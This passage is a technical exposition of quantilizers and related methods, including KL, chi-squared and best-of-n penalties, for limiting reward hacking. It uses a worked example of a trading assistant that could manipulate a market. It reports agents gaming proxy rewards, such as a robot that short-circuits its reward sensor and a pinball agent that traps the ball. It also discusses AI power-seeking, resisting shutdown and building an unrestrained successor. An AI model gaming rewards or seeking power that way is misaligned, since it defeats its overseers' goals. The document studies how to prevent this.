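Take any rule $S$, and let $t$ be the largest factor by which it raises the probability of any action above the base probability. Imagine an opponent who wants to make $S$ look as bad as possible and may choose any cost function with a base average of $k$. The opponent finds the action $a^*$ whose probability has risen by the factor $t$, and puts the entire cost there. To keep the average at $k$, this one action must cost $k/\pi_0(a^*)$. The expected cost under $S$ is then

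$$S(a^*)\,\frac{k}{\pi_0(a^*)}=tk.$$

By the same argument as before, no cost function gives a worse result than this, so limiting the worst-case cost means limiting $t$. If no action may become more than $t$ times as likely, the rule that earns the most proxy reward raises the highest-ranked actions to that limit, in order, until the probabilities sum to 1. This rule is the quantilizer with $q=1/t$.

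For example, an assistant could copy the traders on 99% of mornings and maximise profit on the other 1%. This raises the probability of manipulation from 0.1% to about 1.1%, so the assistant's worst-case cost is 1.1. Its average profit is 1.99, while a quantilizer with the same worst-case cost has a $q$ of 0.091 and earns 4.07 on average.

If a rule gives a nonzero probability to an action that the base distribution never produces, the opponent can make that action as harmful as they like without changing the average harm under the base distribution, so the rule has no guarantee.

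The theorem depends on the designers knowing so little. An assistant that always takes the aggressive plan has nearly the same worst-case cost as the 0.2-quantilizer and earns slightly less profit, 4 instead of 4.03. By the theorem's standard it is no improvement, but its true value is higher, 4 instead of 3.53. Designers who suspect that the highest profits come from misconduct should cut off the top of the ranking as well as the bottom. The quantilizer keeps the top because the theorem assumes an opponent who is equally free to put the cost on any action.

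Randomness is useful only because the designer is planning for the worst case, as if an opponent chose the hidden costs. A designer with reliable probabilities for every possible hidden cost could calculate the expected true value of each plan and choose the best. One argument for planning for the worst case is that a strong optimiser tends to find the proxy's errors. But doing so wastes anything the designers know about where those errors are.

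In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) assume that the designers know how strongly the proxy correlates with the true reward under the base policy, and look for the policy that does best against the least favourable true reward with that correlation. Their solution penalises the policy's overall distance from the base policy, with no fixed cap on how much more likely an action can become. The penalty matters more when the correlation is weak. In the trading example, the proxy is exactly right on 99.9% of the traders' mornings, but the correlation is only about 0.15 because the one error is so large. As with Taylor's opponent, the least favourable reward can be arbitrarily bad for actions the base policy never takes.

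### Rules that settle on one action

A seemingly simpler approach would be to maximise profit but subtract a penalty for oddness. The assistant chooses the plan with the highest value of

$$\tilde R(a)+\lambda\ln\pi_0(a),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda=2$, manipulation scores about −3.8 and the aggressive plan about 0.8, the highest of the four. The assistant takes the aggressive plan every morning and does better than any quantilizer. Its guarantee is good too, since the aggressive plan is common enough that the worst-case cost is only about 0.5.

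Each plan can be divided into 1,000 equally common versions that differ only in the exact size of the orders. Every version is 1,000 times rarer than the original plan, so all the scores fall by the same amount and the ranking of the plans stays the same. The assistant picks the version of the aggressive plan that is very slightly more profitable than the rest. That version has a base probability of 0.000199, so an opponent could give it a hidden cost of about 500 without breaking the limit on the traders' average cost, and the assistant would incur it every morning. With a million versions of each plan, the hidden cost could be about 500,000.

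Continuous actions can be divided this way without end. The probability that a trader chooses one exact order size is zero, so any rule that settles on a single action has an unlimited worst-case cost. Carey points out that this applies to every algorithm that picks one action to maximise a weighted sum of reward and resemblance to the demonstrations. The penalty for departing from the demonstrations discourages rare kinds of action, but it doesn't stop the algorithm from putting all its probability on one action of a common kind. A quantilizer spreads its probability over all the versions in the top fraction, so dividing them more finely doesn't change its bound. Unlike a penalty on each action, a penalty on the whole policy's divergence also discourages this concentration.

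How much this matters depends on the task. Hidden costs in trading probably change gradually with the size of an order, so similar versions have similar costs, and the assistant that settles on a single version is nearly as safe as it was with four plans. Settling on a single version is riskier with computer commands, because one changed character can turn a harmless command into one that deletes a company's files.

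### When the proxy also omits benefits

Taylor's theorem assumes that the proxy omits only harms. Carey asked what happens if it also omits benefits. Let $h(a)$ be the hidden (or implicit) reward, negative for a cost and positive for a benefit. Carey's only assumption about the demonstrators is that their average hidden reward is at least $-k$. The reasoning is that a good teacher who forgets to write something down should at least demonstrate it. The rule with the best guarantee depends on how large the hidden rewards can be.

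| Possible hidden rewards | Rule with the best guarantee | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|
| At most $b$, with no lower limit | Quantilizing, for some $q$ | $\mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[\tilde R]+b-(b+k)/q$ |
| At least $-m$, with no upper limit | Copying or maximising, whichever is better | The larger of $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\tilde R]-k$ and $\max_a\tilde R(a)-m$ |
| No limit in either direction | Copying | $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\tilde R]-k$ |

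#### Limited benefits, unlimited harm

With $b=0$, the first row is Taylor's original result. For positive $b$, the proof treats the shortfall $b-h(a)$ as the cost. The shortfall is never negative, and its average under the base distribution is at most $b+k$, so the three-line proof applies.

However, even small hidden benefits weaken the guarantee considerably. Suppose a hidden benefit of 1 is possible and $k$ is still 0.1. The cautious and ordinary plans might each have this benefit, while the other two plans have a hidden loss of 4.5. The traders' average hidden reward is $0.8\times1-0.2\times4.5=-0.1$, which is within the limit. But the 0.2-quantilizer never chooses the plans with the benefit, so it loses 4.5 every time. If benefits can exceed about 0.8, the best $q$ for the trading assistant is 1, which means it should copy the traders.

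#### Limited harm, unlimited benefits

In the second case the designers know the worst possible hidden loss, $m$. If $m$ is 5, maximising guarantees $10-5=5$ and copying guarantees 1.806. The 0.2-quantilizer guarantees only $4.03-5=-0.97$, because its two plans could both have the full loss while hidden benefits on the other two plans keep the traders' average loss within its limit. Here the quantilizer, a compromise between maximising and copying, has a lower guarantee than either.

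Carey's proof extends this to any rule. It splits the rule into a share that copies the base distribution and a remainder that avoids at least one of the base distribution's actions. An opponent can give every action in the remainder the full loss $m$, and give the avoided action enough benefit to keep the base average at $-k$. The rule's true value is then a weighted average of the value copying guarantees and a value no higher than maximising guarantees, so it can't exceed the larger of the two guarantees.

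Manipulation actually has a hidden cost of 100, so maximising guarantees only −90 and copying is the better choice. The two are equally good when $m$ is about 8.2.

#### No limits

In the third case, a quantilizer with any $q$ below 1 has no guarantee. Suppose the cautious plan has a hidden benefit of 10, perhaps because it calms the market in a crisis, and the aggressive plan has a hidden loss of 25. Manipulation still has its hidden cost of 100. The traders' average hidden reward is

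$$0.5\times10-0.199\times25-0.001\times100=-0.075,$$

which is slightly better than before. The 0.2-quantilizer never takes the cautious plan, and its average hidden reward is

$$-0.995\times25-0.005\times100\approx-25.4.$$

Its profit of 4.03 makes little difference to that, while the traders' true value is still about 1.8.

The cost bound still holds. The traders' losses, counted without the benefits, average 5.075, and the quantilizer's average exactly five times that. But the traders' benefits almost cancel their losses, so you can't tell from their overall average how large the losses are. The benefits and losses could both be 100 times larger and still nearly cancel.

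The same construction works against any rule that isn't an exact copy of the base distribution. Such a rule must take some action more often than the base distribution and another less often. An opponent can put a loss on the first and a benefit on the second, balanced so that the base average doesn't change, and then increase both without limit. A cloned policy with even a tiny error is such a rule, so in practice no learned policy has a guarantee in this case.

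A quantilizer can still do well without a guarantee. If the hidden rewards are unrelated to the proxy's ranking, selecting by the proxy leaves their average unchanged. If the cautious plan had the hidden loss of 10 and the aggressive plan the hidden benefit of 25, the hidden effects would add about 24 to the 0.2-quantilizer's profit. The danger comes from tasks where selecting for the proxy removes something valuable that people do without being told.

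MIRI reports a related limitation from Taylor's paper, which is that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. This could be true of any decision with large and lasting side effects. A person's ordinary choices might do great good about as often as great harm, so the two roughly cancel, but a quantilizer could keep the harm and lose the good. For a narrower task, such as filling in a form or sorting parts in a factory, it is more reasonable to assume that ordinary behaviour has no large benefits that the designers forgot to mention.

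## Quantilizers over many decisions, in experiments and under criticism

Taylor's guarantee covers a single choice, but the trading assistant chooses a plan every morning. Whether the factor of $1/q$ still holds after a year depends on how the harms from different mornings combine.

### Harms that add up and harms that build up

If each morning's harm is separate, the total harm is the sum of the daily harms. The quantilizer's average harm each day is at most $1/q$ times the traders' average, so the same limit applies to the total. Over 250 trading days, the traders cause an average hidden cost of 25, so a 0.2-quantilizer causes at most 125 on average. Taylor's original analysis of repeated choices assumes this kind of independence.

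Other harms come from a pattern of decisions. Suppose the aggressive plan adds to the same position each time, and after ten aggressive mornings in a row the firm's position is so large that selling it would crash the market. The traders take the aggressive plan with probability 0.199 each morning, so the chance that they take it ten times in a row is $0.199^{10}$, or about one in ten million. A daily 0.2-quantilizer takes it with probability 0.995 each morning, so the chance of ten in a row is about 95%. The quantilizer makes the pattern $5^{10}$, or nearly ten million, times as likely, although it makes no plan more than five times as likely on any one morning.

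Over $T$ decisions the factor can reach $(1/q)^T$, which grows large even when selection is mild. With $q=0.9$, the assistant discards only the bottom tenth of the base distribution at each decision, but after 100 decisions a pattern could be about 38,000 times as likely as under the base distribution.

### Quantilizing whole policies

One remedy is to treat each ten-day sequence of plans as a single action. Engineers could rank the sequences by total profit and pick one at random from the top 20%, measured by base probability. No sequence, even one with a harmful pattern, would then be more than five times as likely as it was under the base distribution.

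| Method | Average profit over ten mornings | Hidden cost of manipulation | Chance of ten aggressive mornings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the traders | 19.1 | 1 | 1 in 10 million |
| 0.2-quantilizer over whole sequences | 24.4 | 4.7 | 1 in 2 million |
| 0.2-quantilizer each morning | 40.3 | 5 | 95% |

Choosing whole sequences leads to almost as much manipulation as choosing daily, but earns only a quarter of the extra profit. If harms really are separate, this protection gives up most of the benefit of quantilizing without any real gain in safety.

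An assistant that responds to events needs a policy rather than a fixed sequence of actions. In principle, engineers could rank policies by expected return and pick one from the top fraction. But most tasks have far too many policies to list, and they would also need a base distribution over policies.

### Kosoy's version for Markov decision processes

In 2018 the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy worked out a version of the quantilizer for finite Markov decision processes that doesn't list policies. It assumes that each state has a fixed, hidden, non-negative penalty. An episode's total penalty is the discounted sum of the penalties for the states visited. The designers don't know the penalties, only that they average at most $k$ under the base policy.

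Let $\mu_\pi(s)$ be the share of time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$, with later steps discounted. As in Taylor's optimality proof, an opponent does the most damage by putting the whole penalty on the state whose share has grown by the largest factor. The policy with the best guarantee therefore solves

$$\max_\pi\;\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu_\pi}[\tilde R(s)]-k\,\max_s\frac{\mu_\pi(s)}{\mu_{\pi_0}(s)}\Big).$$

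A policy has to pass through some states to reach others, so in general the answer is not the top fraction of any ranking. If a policy could produce any distribution over states, the answer would be an ordinary quantilizer.

Kosoy's follow-up, *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, finds this policy with a linear program, which maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints. The unknowns are the policy's occupancy measure $\phi(s,a)$ and the guaranteed value $v$. One group of constraints makes $\phi$ an occupancy measure that some policy can achieve, and another sets it to zero in states that the base policy never visits. For every other state $s$, the program requires

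$$v\;\le\;\sum_{s',a}\phi(s',a)\,\tilde R(s')\;-\;k\,\frac{\sum_a\phi(s,a)}{\mu_{\pi_0}(s)}.$$

Each of these constraints covers one place where the opponent could put the penalty. The program maximises $v$, and in each state the policy chooses each action with probability proportional to $\phi(s,a)$. The program has one unknown for each state-action pair, plus one for $v$. Because algorithms can solve linear programs in polynomial time, quantilizing in this sense is not fundamentally harder than maximising.

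The penalty is attached to states, so the method guards against a harmful pattern only if the state records it. If the state includes a count of consecutive aggressive mornings, the traders almost never reach a count of ten, and the constraint for that state penalises the assistant for reaching it often. The count has only 11 possible values. But if any pattern over ten mornings could be harmful, the state has to record all ten plans, which have about a million combinations. The method also needs the transition rule and the share of time that the base policy spends in each state.

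### Experiments with corrupted rewards

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied agents that observe a false reward in a few states. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum score. Their simplest quantilizer explores every state, picks one at random from those whose observed reward is at least $\delta$, and stays there. The base distribution is uniform over states.

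Suppose that $m$ of the $N$ states are corrupt, that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that at least a share $1-\delta$ of the states reach the threshold. The agent then chooses among at least $(1-\delta)N$ states, of which at most $m$ are worthless, so its average true reward is at least

$$\delta\Big(1-\frac{m}{(1-\delta)N}\Big).$$

The best threshold is $\delta=1-\sqrt{m/N}$, which guarantees $(1-\sqrt{m/N})^2$, or about 0.94 if 0.1% of the states are corrupt. Under the same assumptions, a reward maximiser can end up with almost no true reward. A Bayesian agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one can also end up with almost none, because it too settles on a single state, which may be corrupt.

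The researchers tested this on a grid of 25 tiles. The grid had one, two or four goal tiles, each with a true reward of 0.9, and one corrupt tile that showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0. They compared the quantilizer with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and with a "softmax" variant that chooses actions more randomly. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs, shown for the quantilizer as a range over three thresholds. The last column gives the expected true reward from picking one of the high-scoring tiles uniformly at random.

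| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax | Quantilizer | Fair random pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05–0.38 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.67–0.77 | 0.72 |

With two or four goal tiles, the quantilizer did about as well as theory predicts. With one goal tile, it did worse than a fair random pick would have at every threshold, and it isn't clear why. Results varied a lot between runs because an agent that picked the corrupt tile stayed there.

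The softmax results show that randomness alone doesn't help much. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent with many actions that lead to a corrupt state and only one that leads to a good state. An agent that picks an action at random will nearly always end up in the corrupt state, but one that picks between the two states at random will end up there only half the time. Sampling from high-reward policies has the same weakness as picking actions at random, since thousands of those policies may get their reward from the same corrupt state.

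Their general algorithm therefore chooses among policies that draw their rewards from separate sets of states. It has to evaluate every fixed, deterministic policy, and even the small grid has $5^{25}$ of them, about 300 quadrillion. The researchers call the algorithm unsuitable for practical use.

### Experiments with human demonstrations

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a proxy reward that a maximiser could exploit.

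| Task | Demonstrations | Proxy reward | True reward | What the maximiser did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Position to the right | Reaching the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Forward lean | Time before falling plus distance | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

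Carey ranked the recorded episodes by proxy reward, kept the top fraction, and trained a clone on them. This amounts to quantilizing over whole episodes, plus the usual errors of behaviour cloning. Carey trained five clones for each value of $q$.

The quantilizers earned more true reward than the maximiser in all three tasks. But in Mountain Car and Video Pinball they did somewhat worse than a clone of all the demonstrations, so their advantage over the maximiser there came from copying people rather than from selecting the better episodes. Selection clearly helped only in Hopper, and only at $q=0.01$.

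These results don't follow the theory closely. Video Pinball is the only task where the quantilizer has a guarantee, because trapping the ball can only lower the true reward. But even the proxy score showed no clear trend there as $q$ fell, so the clones seem not to have learned what made the selected games better. Lack of data may be part of the reason, since the top 1% is only 4 episodes in Video Pinball, compared with 9 in Mountain Car and 38 in Hopper.

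Later experiments have mostly studied best-of-$n$ sampling, a close relative of quantilization in which a language model writes $n$ answers and the system returns the one with the highest proxy score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) used a pool of 12,600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. Where reward hacking occurred, the true reward rose with $n$ up to a point and then fell. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) tested up to 512 samples and reduced the problem by combining the reward model's score with a measure of how familiar the answer looked.

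### Trust in the base distribution

A quantilizer is only as safe as its base distribution, and Demski and Garrabrant ask where trusted distributions are supposed to come from. For tasks that people already do, one answer is records of their work.

A learned copy of those people is less reliable, because selection multiplies the copy's errors. Suppose a model of the traders manipulates the market on 1% of mornings instead of 0.1%. A 0.2-quantilizer built on this model can manipulate it on 5% of mornings, fifty times as often as the traders. The guarantee still holds, but only relative to the model rather than the traders.

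### Turning the dial too far

The best-of-$n$ results support part of Demski and Garrabrant's warning that lowering $q$ seems to help until the system suddenly fails. A larger $n$ corresponds to a smaller $q$, and someone who watched only the proxy score would have seen no reason to stop increasing $n$.

The usual reply is that designers should set $q$ in advance, using what they know about the proxy's errors, and not adjust it based on the results. That requires a usable estimate of those errors.

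### Building a successor

Demski and Garrabrant also raise the problem that a quantilizing agent has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it modifies itself or builds another agent. The cost bound keeps plans to build a maximiser rare in a single decision, but it is much weaker over many decisions. If building a maximiser takes 20 daily steps, each ordinary by itself, a 0.2-quantilizer choosing each day's step could make the whole project up to $5^{20}$, or about 95 trillion, times as likely. The AI safety researcher Jeremy Gillen suggests adding a separate penalty for plans that would give the system much more power than expected.

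### A maximiser with a few bits of choice

Another objection is that a quantilizer is little more than a maximiser that can output only a short message. If plans are drawn at random from the base distribution and numbered in order, one from the top fraction $q$ usually turns up within a few times $1/q$ draws. Specifying its number therefore takes about $\log_2(1/q)$ bits, which is about 7 bits for $q=0.01$ and 20 bits for one in a million. A maximiser that can output that many bits, plus a fixed number more, can match the quantilizer's proxy reward.

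The comparison also works in reverse if the base distribution favours plans with short descriptions. The best plan that $n$ bits can describe then has a base probability of roughly $2^{-n}$, and a quantilizer with $q$ slightly below that probability does at least as well as this plan. On this argument, doubts about whether limiting a system's output makes it safe also apply to quantilizers.

But the argument compares proxy rewards rather than harm. A maximiser restricted to a list of 100 random plans makes no plan more than 100 times as likely, so it has a guarantee like a quantilizer's. A maximiser that can use its bits freely has no such guarantee, because it can choose a plan such as "run this optimisation program", which may take few bits to specify but which people seldom carry out. Each extra bit also doubles the factor by which harm can grow, so ten extra bits multiply it by 1,024.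 The objection is therefore convincing for a base distribution that favours short programs, but much less so for one made from records of human behaviour.

### Seeking power

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves that some agents other than maximisers also tend to keep their options open. It illustrates this with the video game Pac-Man, where the player can die at once or survive and reach a cherry or an apple. For any goal that ranks death first, swapping death's score with the cherry's or the apple's gives two other goals for which survival is better. At least twice as many goals therefore favour survival as death. The same reasoning applies to any agent whose choices change in this way when the scores are swapped.

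A quantilizer with a uniform base distribution is such an agent, because swapping the scores of two outcomes swaps their probabilities. So choosing at random from the top fraction doesn't by itself remove the tendency to seek power.

A different base distribution can remove it. Suppose the recorded players die immediately in 90% of games, reach the cherry in 5% and reach the apple in 5%. A 0.5-quantilizer then chooses death at least 80% of the time, even when death has the lowest score. Designers who want an assistant that doesn't collect resources or resist shutdown need a base distribution in which such behaviour is rare, and a $q$ large enough to keep it rare.

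### Choosing q from the proxy's error

Suppose the proxy overestimates the true reward by at most $c$ on average under the base distribution, and the designers can accept an average overestimate of $r$ after selection. Demski and Garrabrant's rule is then

$$q=\frac{c}{r}.$$

For the trading firm, an average error of 0.1 and an acceptable error of 0.5 give $q=0.2$.

Gillen (2023), in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, proposes taking the error from a generalization bound, an upper limit on a learned model's error on new examples from the same source as its training data. People could judge the outcomes of some ordinary behaviour that was not in the proxy's training data, and engineers could compare those judgments with the proxy's predictions. A better proxy would then automatically permit more optimisation.

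Rare errors make this as difficult as estimating the traders' hidden cost from records. To justify $c=0.1$ at 95% confidence, the firm would need about 3,000 mornings, or 12 years of trading, without any manipulation, and the traders would almost certainly manipulate the market at least once in that time. Bounds derived from theory don't require new data but can be very loose. Gillen cites one that limits a digit classifier's error to about 16% when its actual error is about 1.8%. If $c$ is nine times too large, so is $q$, and an intended 0.1-quantilizer becomes a 0.9-quantilizer, which does little more than copy the base distribution.

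Gillen's calculation also allows for uncertainty about each policy's value, and it doesn't always produce a quantilizer. In a toy example with 40 policies, it sometimes avoids the highest-ranked ones because their estimated values are too uncertain. A reader commented on Gillen's post that nearly every method of restraining an optimiser is optimal for some worst-case problem. Taylor's theorem therefore doesn't settle which method to use. That depends on which kinds of error are likely in practice.

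### How to train a quantilizer

When $q$ is 0.1, a quantilizer can make a single choice with little computation by drawing some plans and picking one at random from the top tenth. When $q$ is one in a million, engineers need millions of plans and must score each one without carrying it out. For long tasks, no practical method has an established guarantee. *Quantilization*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a design anyone could build. One contributor to a proposal for risk-averse AI from the research organisation Forethought calls training a quantilizer an open problem.

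Benjamin Kolb's project proposal *Scalable Soft Optimization* outlines one approach. The designers choose a target return $\beta$ and aim to sample from the base policy's episodes that reach it. If the base policy reaches the target with probability $q$, this is a $q$-quantilizer over whole episodes. To produce such episodes one action at a time, the trained policy multiplies each action's base probability by its chance of success:

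$$\pi(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_0(a\mid s)\;\Pr{}_{\!\pi_0}(\text{return}\ge\beta\mid s,a).$$

The state must include the reward collected so far. A network could learn the chance of success using a variant of soft Q-learning, an existing reinforcement learning algorithm. In the simplest variant, engineers cap the return smoothly at about $\beta$, so the policy gains nothing by exceeding the target.

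The formula reproduces the quantilizer exactly in a deterministic environment, but not in a random one. Suppose the trading assistant aims for a profit of at least 8 over two mornings, and on one morning in ten the market closes early, so that every honest plan earns nothing. The traders reach the target 3.4% of the time, so a true quantilizer would manipulate at most 29 times as often as they do. But if the market closes early on the first morning, only manipulation can still reach the target, so the formula makes the assistant certain to manipulate on the second. Overall, the assistant manipulates about 76 times as often as the traders.

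Soft Q-learning includes an adjustment that prevents this kind of risk-seeking, but Kolb expects a quantilizer to need further changes. Kolb proposes comparing the method with existing algorithms on standard tasks with deliberately added reward hacks, or on small language models, but reports no results.

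## KL penalties, best-of-n sampling and chi-squared penalties

Developers of language models already limit optimisation in two ways that are simpler than training a quantilizer. Best-of-n sampling returns the highest-scoring of $n$ finished answers, while a KL penalty keeps a model close to its starting point during training. Both resemble quantilization, but only best-of-n sampling has the same guarantee.

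### Best-of-n sampling

The scores usually come from a reward model, a network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. An answer can be selected only if it is among the $n$ drawn, so it is at most $n$ times as likely to be selected as it is to appear in a single draw. The quantilizer's cost bound therefore applies with $n$ in place of $1/q$.

For the trading assistant, best-of-5 and the 0.2-quantilizer have the same cap, and both manipulate the market on about 0.5% of mornings. But best-of-5 earns an average profit of 3.34, compared with 4.03 for the quantilizer. It earns less because on a third of mornings none of its five draws is better than the ordinary plan.

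Wahi cites a proof by Beirami and colleagues that the KL divergence of best-of-n from the base policy is at most $\ln n-(n-1)/n$ nats, which is 3.6 nats for $n=100$ and 5.9 nats for $n=1{,}000$. Raising $n$ from 100 to 1,000 increases the limit on KL divergence by 63% but the limit on harm tenfold, so a modest KL divergence is weak evidence of safety.

### The KL penalty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the model itself. It trains the model to score well with the reward model, but subtracts a penalty for moving away from the base policy $\pi_0$, which is the model before this stage of training:

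$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde R]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

The solution reweights the base policy by an exponential of the reward:

$$\pi^*(a)=\frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{\tilde R(a)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_a\pi_0(a)\,e^{\tilde R(a)/\beta}.$$

Writing the objective in terms of $\pi^*$ gives $\beta\ln Z-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$ for any policy $\pi$. The first term is constant and the second is largest when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ maximises the objective.

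If one answer scores $\beta$ points higher than another, its base probability is multiplied by a factor 2.7 times as large. The formula does not cap this factor unless the reward has a maximum. The table shows the effect on the trading assistant.

| Method | Nats from the traders | Factor by which manipulation becomes more likely | Average profit | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, $\beta=10$ | 0.007 | 2.2 | 2.05 | 1.83 |
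| KL penalty, $\beta=5$ | 0.03 | 4.9 | 2.22 | 1.73 |
| KL penalty, $\beta=2$ | 0.33 | 45.5 | 3.01 | −1.54 |
| KL penalty, $\beta=1$ | 3.8 | 604 | 7.39 | −53.0 |
| Best-of-7 | 0.97 | 7 | 3.61 | 2.92 |
| 0.2-quantilizer | 1.61 | 5 | 4.03 | 3.53 |

With $\beta=2$, the assistant's KL divergence from the traders is a fifth of the quantilizer's, but the assistant makes manipulation about 45 times as likely as the traders do, while the quantilizer makes it 5 times as likely. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of this factor over the policy's own actions, so a large increase in the probability of a rare action adds little. Manipulation contributes only 0.17 nats to the assistant's divergence. Raising the probability of a disaster from one in a million to one in a hundred adds only 0.08 nats. Most of the quantilizer's 1.61 nats come from dropping the cautious and ordinary plans, which is harmless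 in this example.

No value of $\beta$ solves the problem. The highest true value is 1.83, at a $\beta$ of about 12, which is barely better than copying the traders. This result depends on how profitable manipulation is, and if manipulation earned 5 instead of 10, the KL-penalised assistant could reach a true value of about 2.4. A quantilizer would do nearly as well as before, because it uses only the ranking of the plans.

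The KL penalty does have a guarantee of its own. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, apply an earlier theorem about an opponent who may subtract an amount $\Delta(a)$ from the reward of each answer. The KL-penalised policy does best against the worst such opponent, provided that

$$\sum_a\pi_0(a)\,e^{\Delta(a)/\beta}\le1.$$

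The exponential rules out large errors, even rare ones. With $\beta=2$, the opponent can subtract at most $2\ln(1/0.001)\approx13.8$ from the reward for manipulation, and can only get near that limit by adding a lot to the rewards of the other plans. The proxy's actual error is 100. Allowing for that would require a $\beta$ of at least 14.5, and the assistant would then do little more than copy.

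Training only approximates the ideal policy, because computing it exactly requires adding up the rewards of every possible continuation of a text. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* describes an approximation that needs no training. It draws a random number from a Poisson distribution, adds one to get $n$, and runs best-of-n. If the reward is an answer's percentile among base answers, this comes within 0.007 nats of the ideal policy with the same average reward. Percentiles also restore a cap, because a reward between 0 and 1 can't multiply any probability by more than $e^{1/\beta}$.

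### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that a KL penalty can fail badly when rewards have no maximum. They prove that if the base policy's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a reward above $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential in $t$, then a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while its KL divergence from the base policy is arbitrarily close to zero.

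The policy leaves most answers unchanged and makes extreme scores slightly more common. It can raise the average score by about 10 if a fraction $10/t$ of its answers score at least $t$. The table compares the penalty when the base probability of such a score is $1/t^2$ (heavy-tailed) and when it is $e^{-t}$ (light-tailed).

| Extreme score $t$ | Share of answers | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
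|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.6 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

When the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, the more extreme the scores a policy favours, the less KL divergence it needs for the same gain in average proxy reward. If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy with almost no KL divergence can't raise the average true reward above the base policy's level, so nearly all of the extra proxy reward is error. The result also applies to language models that write one token at a time, because each token just extends the text and the reward depends only on the finished text.

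When the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit, provided that the true reward has no upper limit. Both conditions matter. The trading example meets the first, because it has only four possible rewards, but fails the second, because its one large error falls on the plan with the lowest true value.

Heavy tails can cause problems for other methods too. Kwa and colleagues study an agent that picks at random from all answers above some score. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the agent's true reward falls back to the base average as the required score rises. Raising the required score is like lowering a quantilizer's $q$ toward zero. At a fixed $q$, a quantilizer's cap prevents it from gaining unlimited proxy reward while staying very close to the base distribution.

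Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models have heavy tails. They scored 30,000 random strings of tokens with two open reward models, and used the larger model to score 16,000 texts from a chat model. The scores looked light-tailed, except for the larger model's scores on random strings, which were ambiguous. They then searched for texts that the larger model would score unusually highly. Replacing 1% of answers with the best text they found would have produced a KL divergence of 13 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03, so the low-KL strategy in the table wasn't available.

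This is reassuring about those two models, but it measures the tails of the rewards rather than of the errors, and a future reward model could behave differently. The theorem also shows only that such policies exist, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think the danger is greater when developers adjust the penalty to hold the KL divergence at a fixed target. Under that approach, once hacking earns a high reward, a policy can raise its score by making the hacks more extreme and letting the quality of its other answers fall. A bounded reward prevents unlimited gains of this kind.

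### Chi-squared divergence and occupancy measures

The chi-squared divergence penalises rare actions much more heavily. It is the average factor by which a policy raises the probability of what it does, minus one:

$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\pi_0})=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\Big[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\pi_0}(s,a)}-1\Big].$$

An action that becomes 1,000 times as likely enters this average as about 1,000, whereas it enters the KL divergence as $\ln1{,}000\approx6.9$.

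Laidlaw and colleagues, in the paper (published in 2025) that defines reward hacking by a correlation that breaks down, use this divergence to limit how much true reward a policy can lose. Let $\tilde z$ and $z$ be the proxy and true rewards, shifted and rescaled so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, and let $r>0$ be their correlation there. Their theorem is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[z]\;\ge\;\frac1r\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[\tilde z]-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\pi_0})}\Big).$$

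One derivation of the bound starts from the proxy's error, $e=\tilde z-rz$, which has mean 0 and variance $1-r^2$ under the base policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to another policy can raise the average of $e$ by at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. Any further improvement in $\tilde z$ must come from $rz$, and dividing by $r$ gives the bound.

This suggests maximising the proxy reward minus $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where $\lambda$ is $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the base policy. The trading assistant then chooses each plan very nearly in proportion to its base probability times (profit − 1). It never takes the cautious plan, and it manipulates on 1% of mornings. The theorem guarantees a true value of about 2.1, and the actual value is 2.4, compared with 1.83 for the best KL penalty. However, the firm could calculate that guarantee only if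 it knew the correlation (0.15) and the spread of the true reward, both of which depend on the hidden cost of manipulation.

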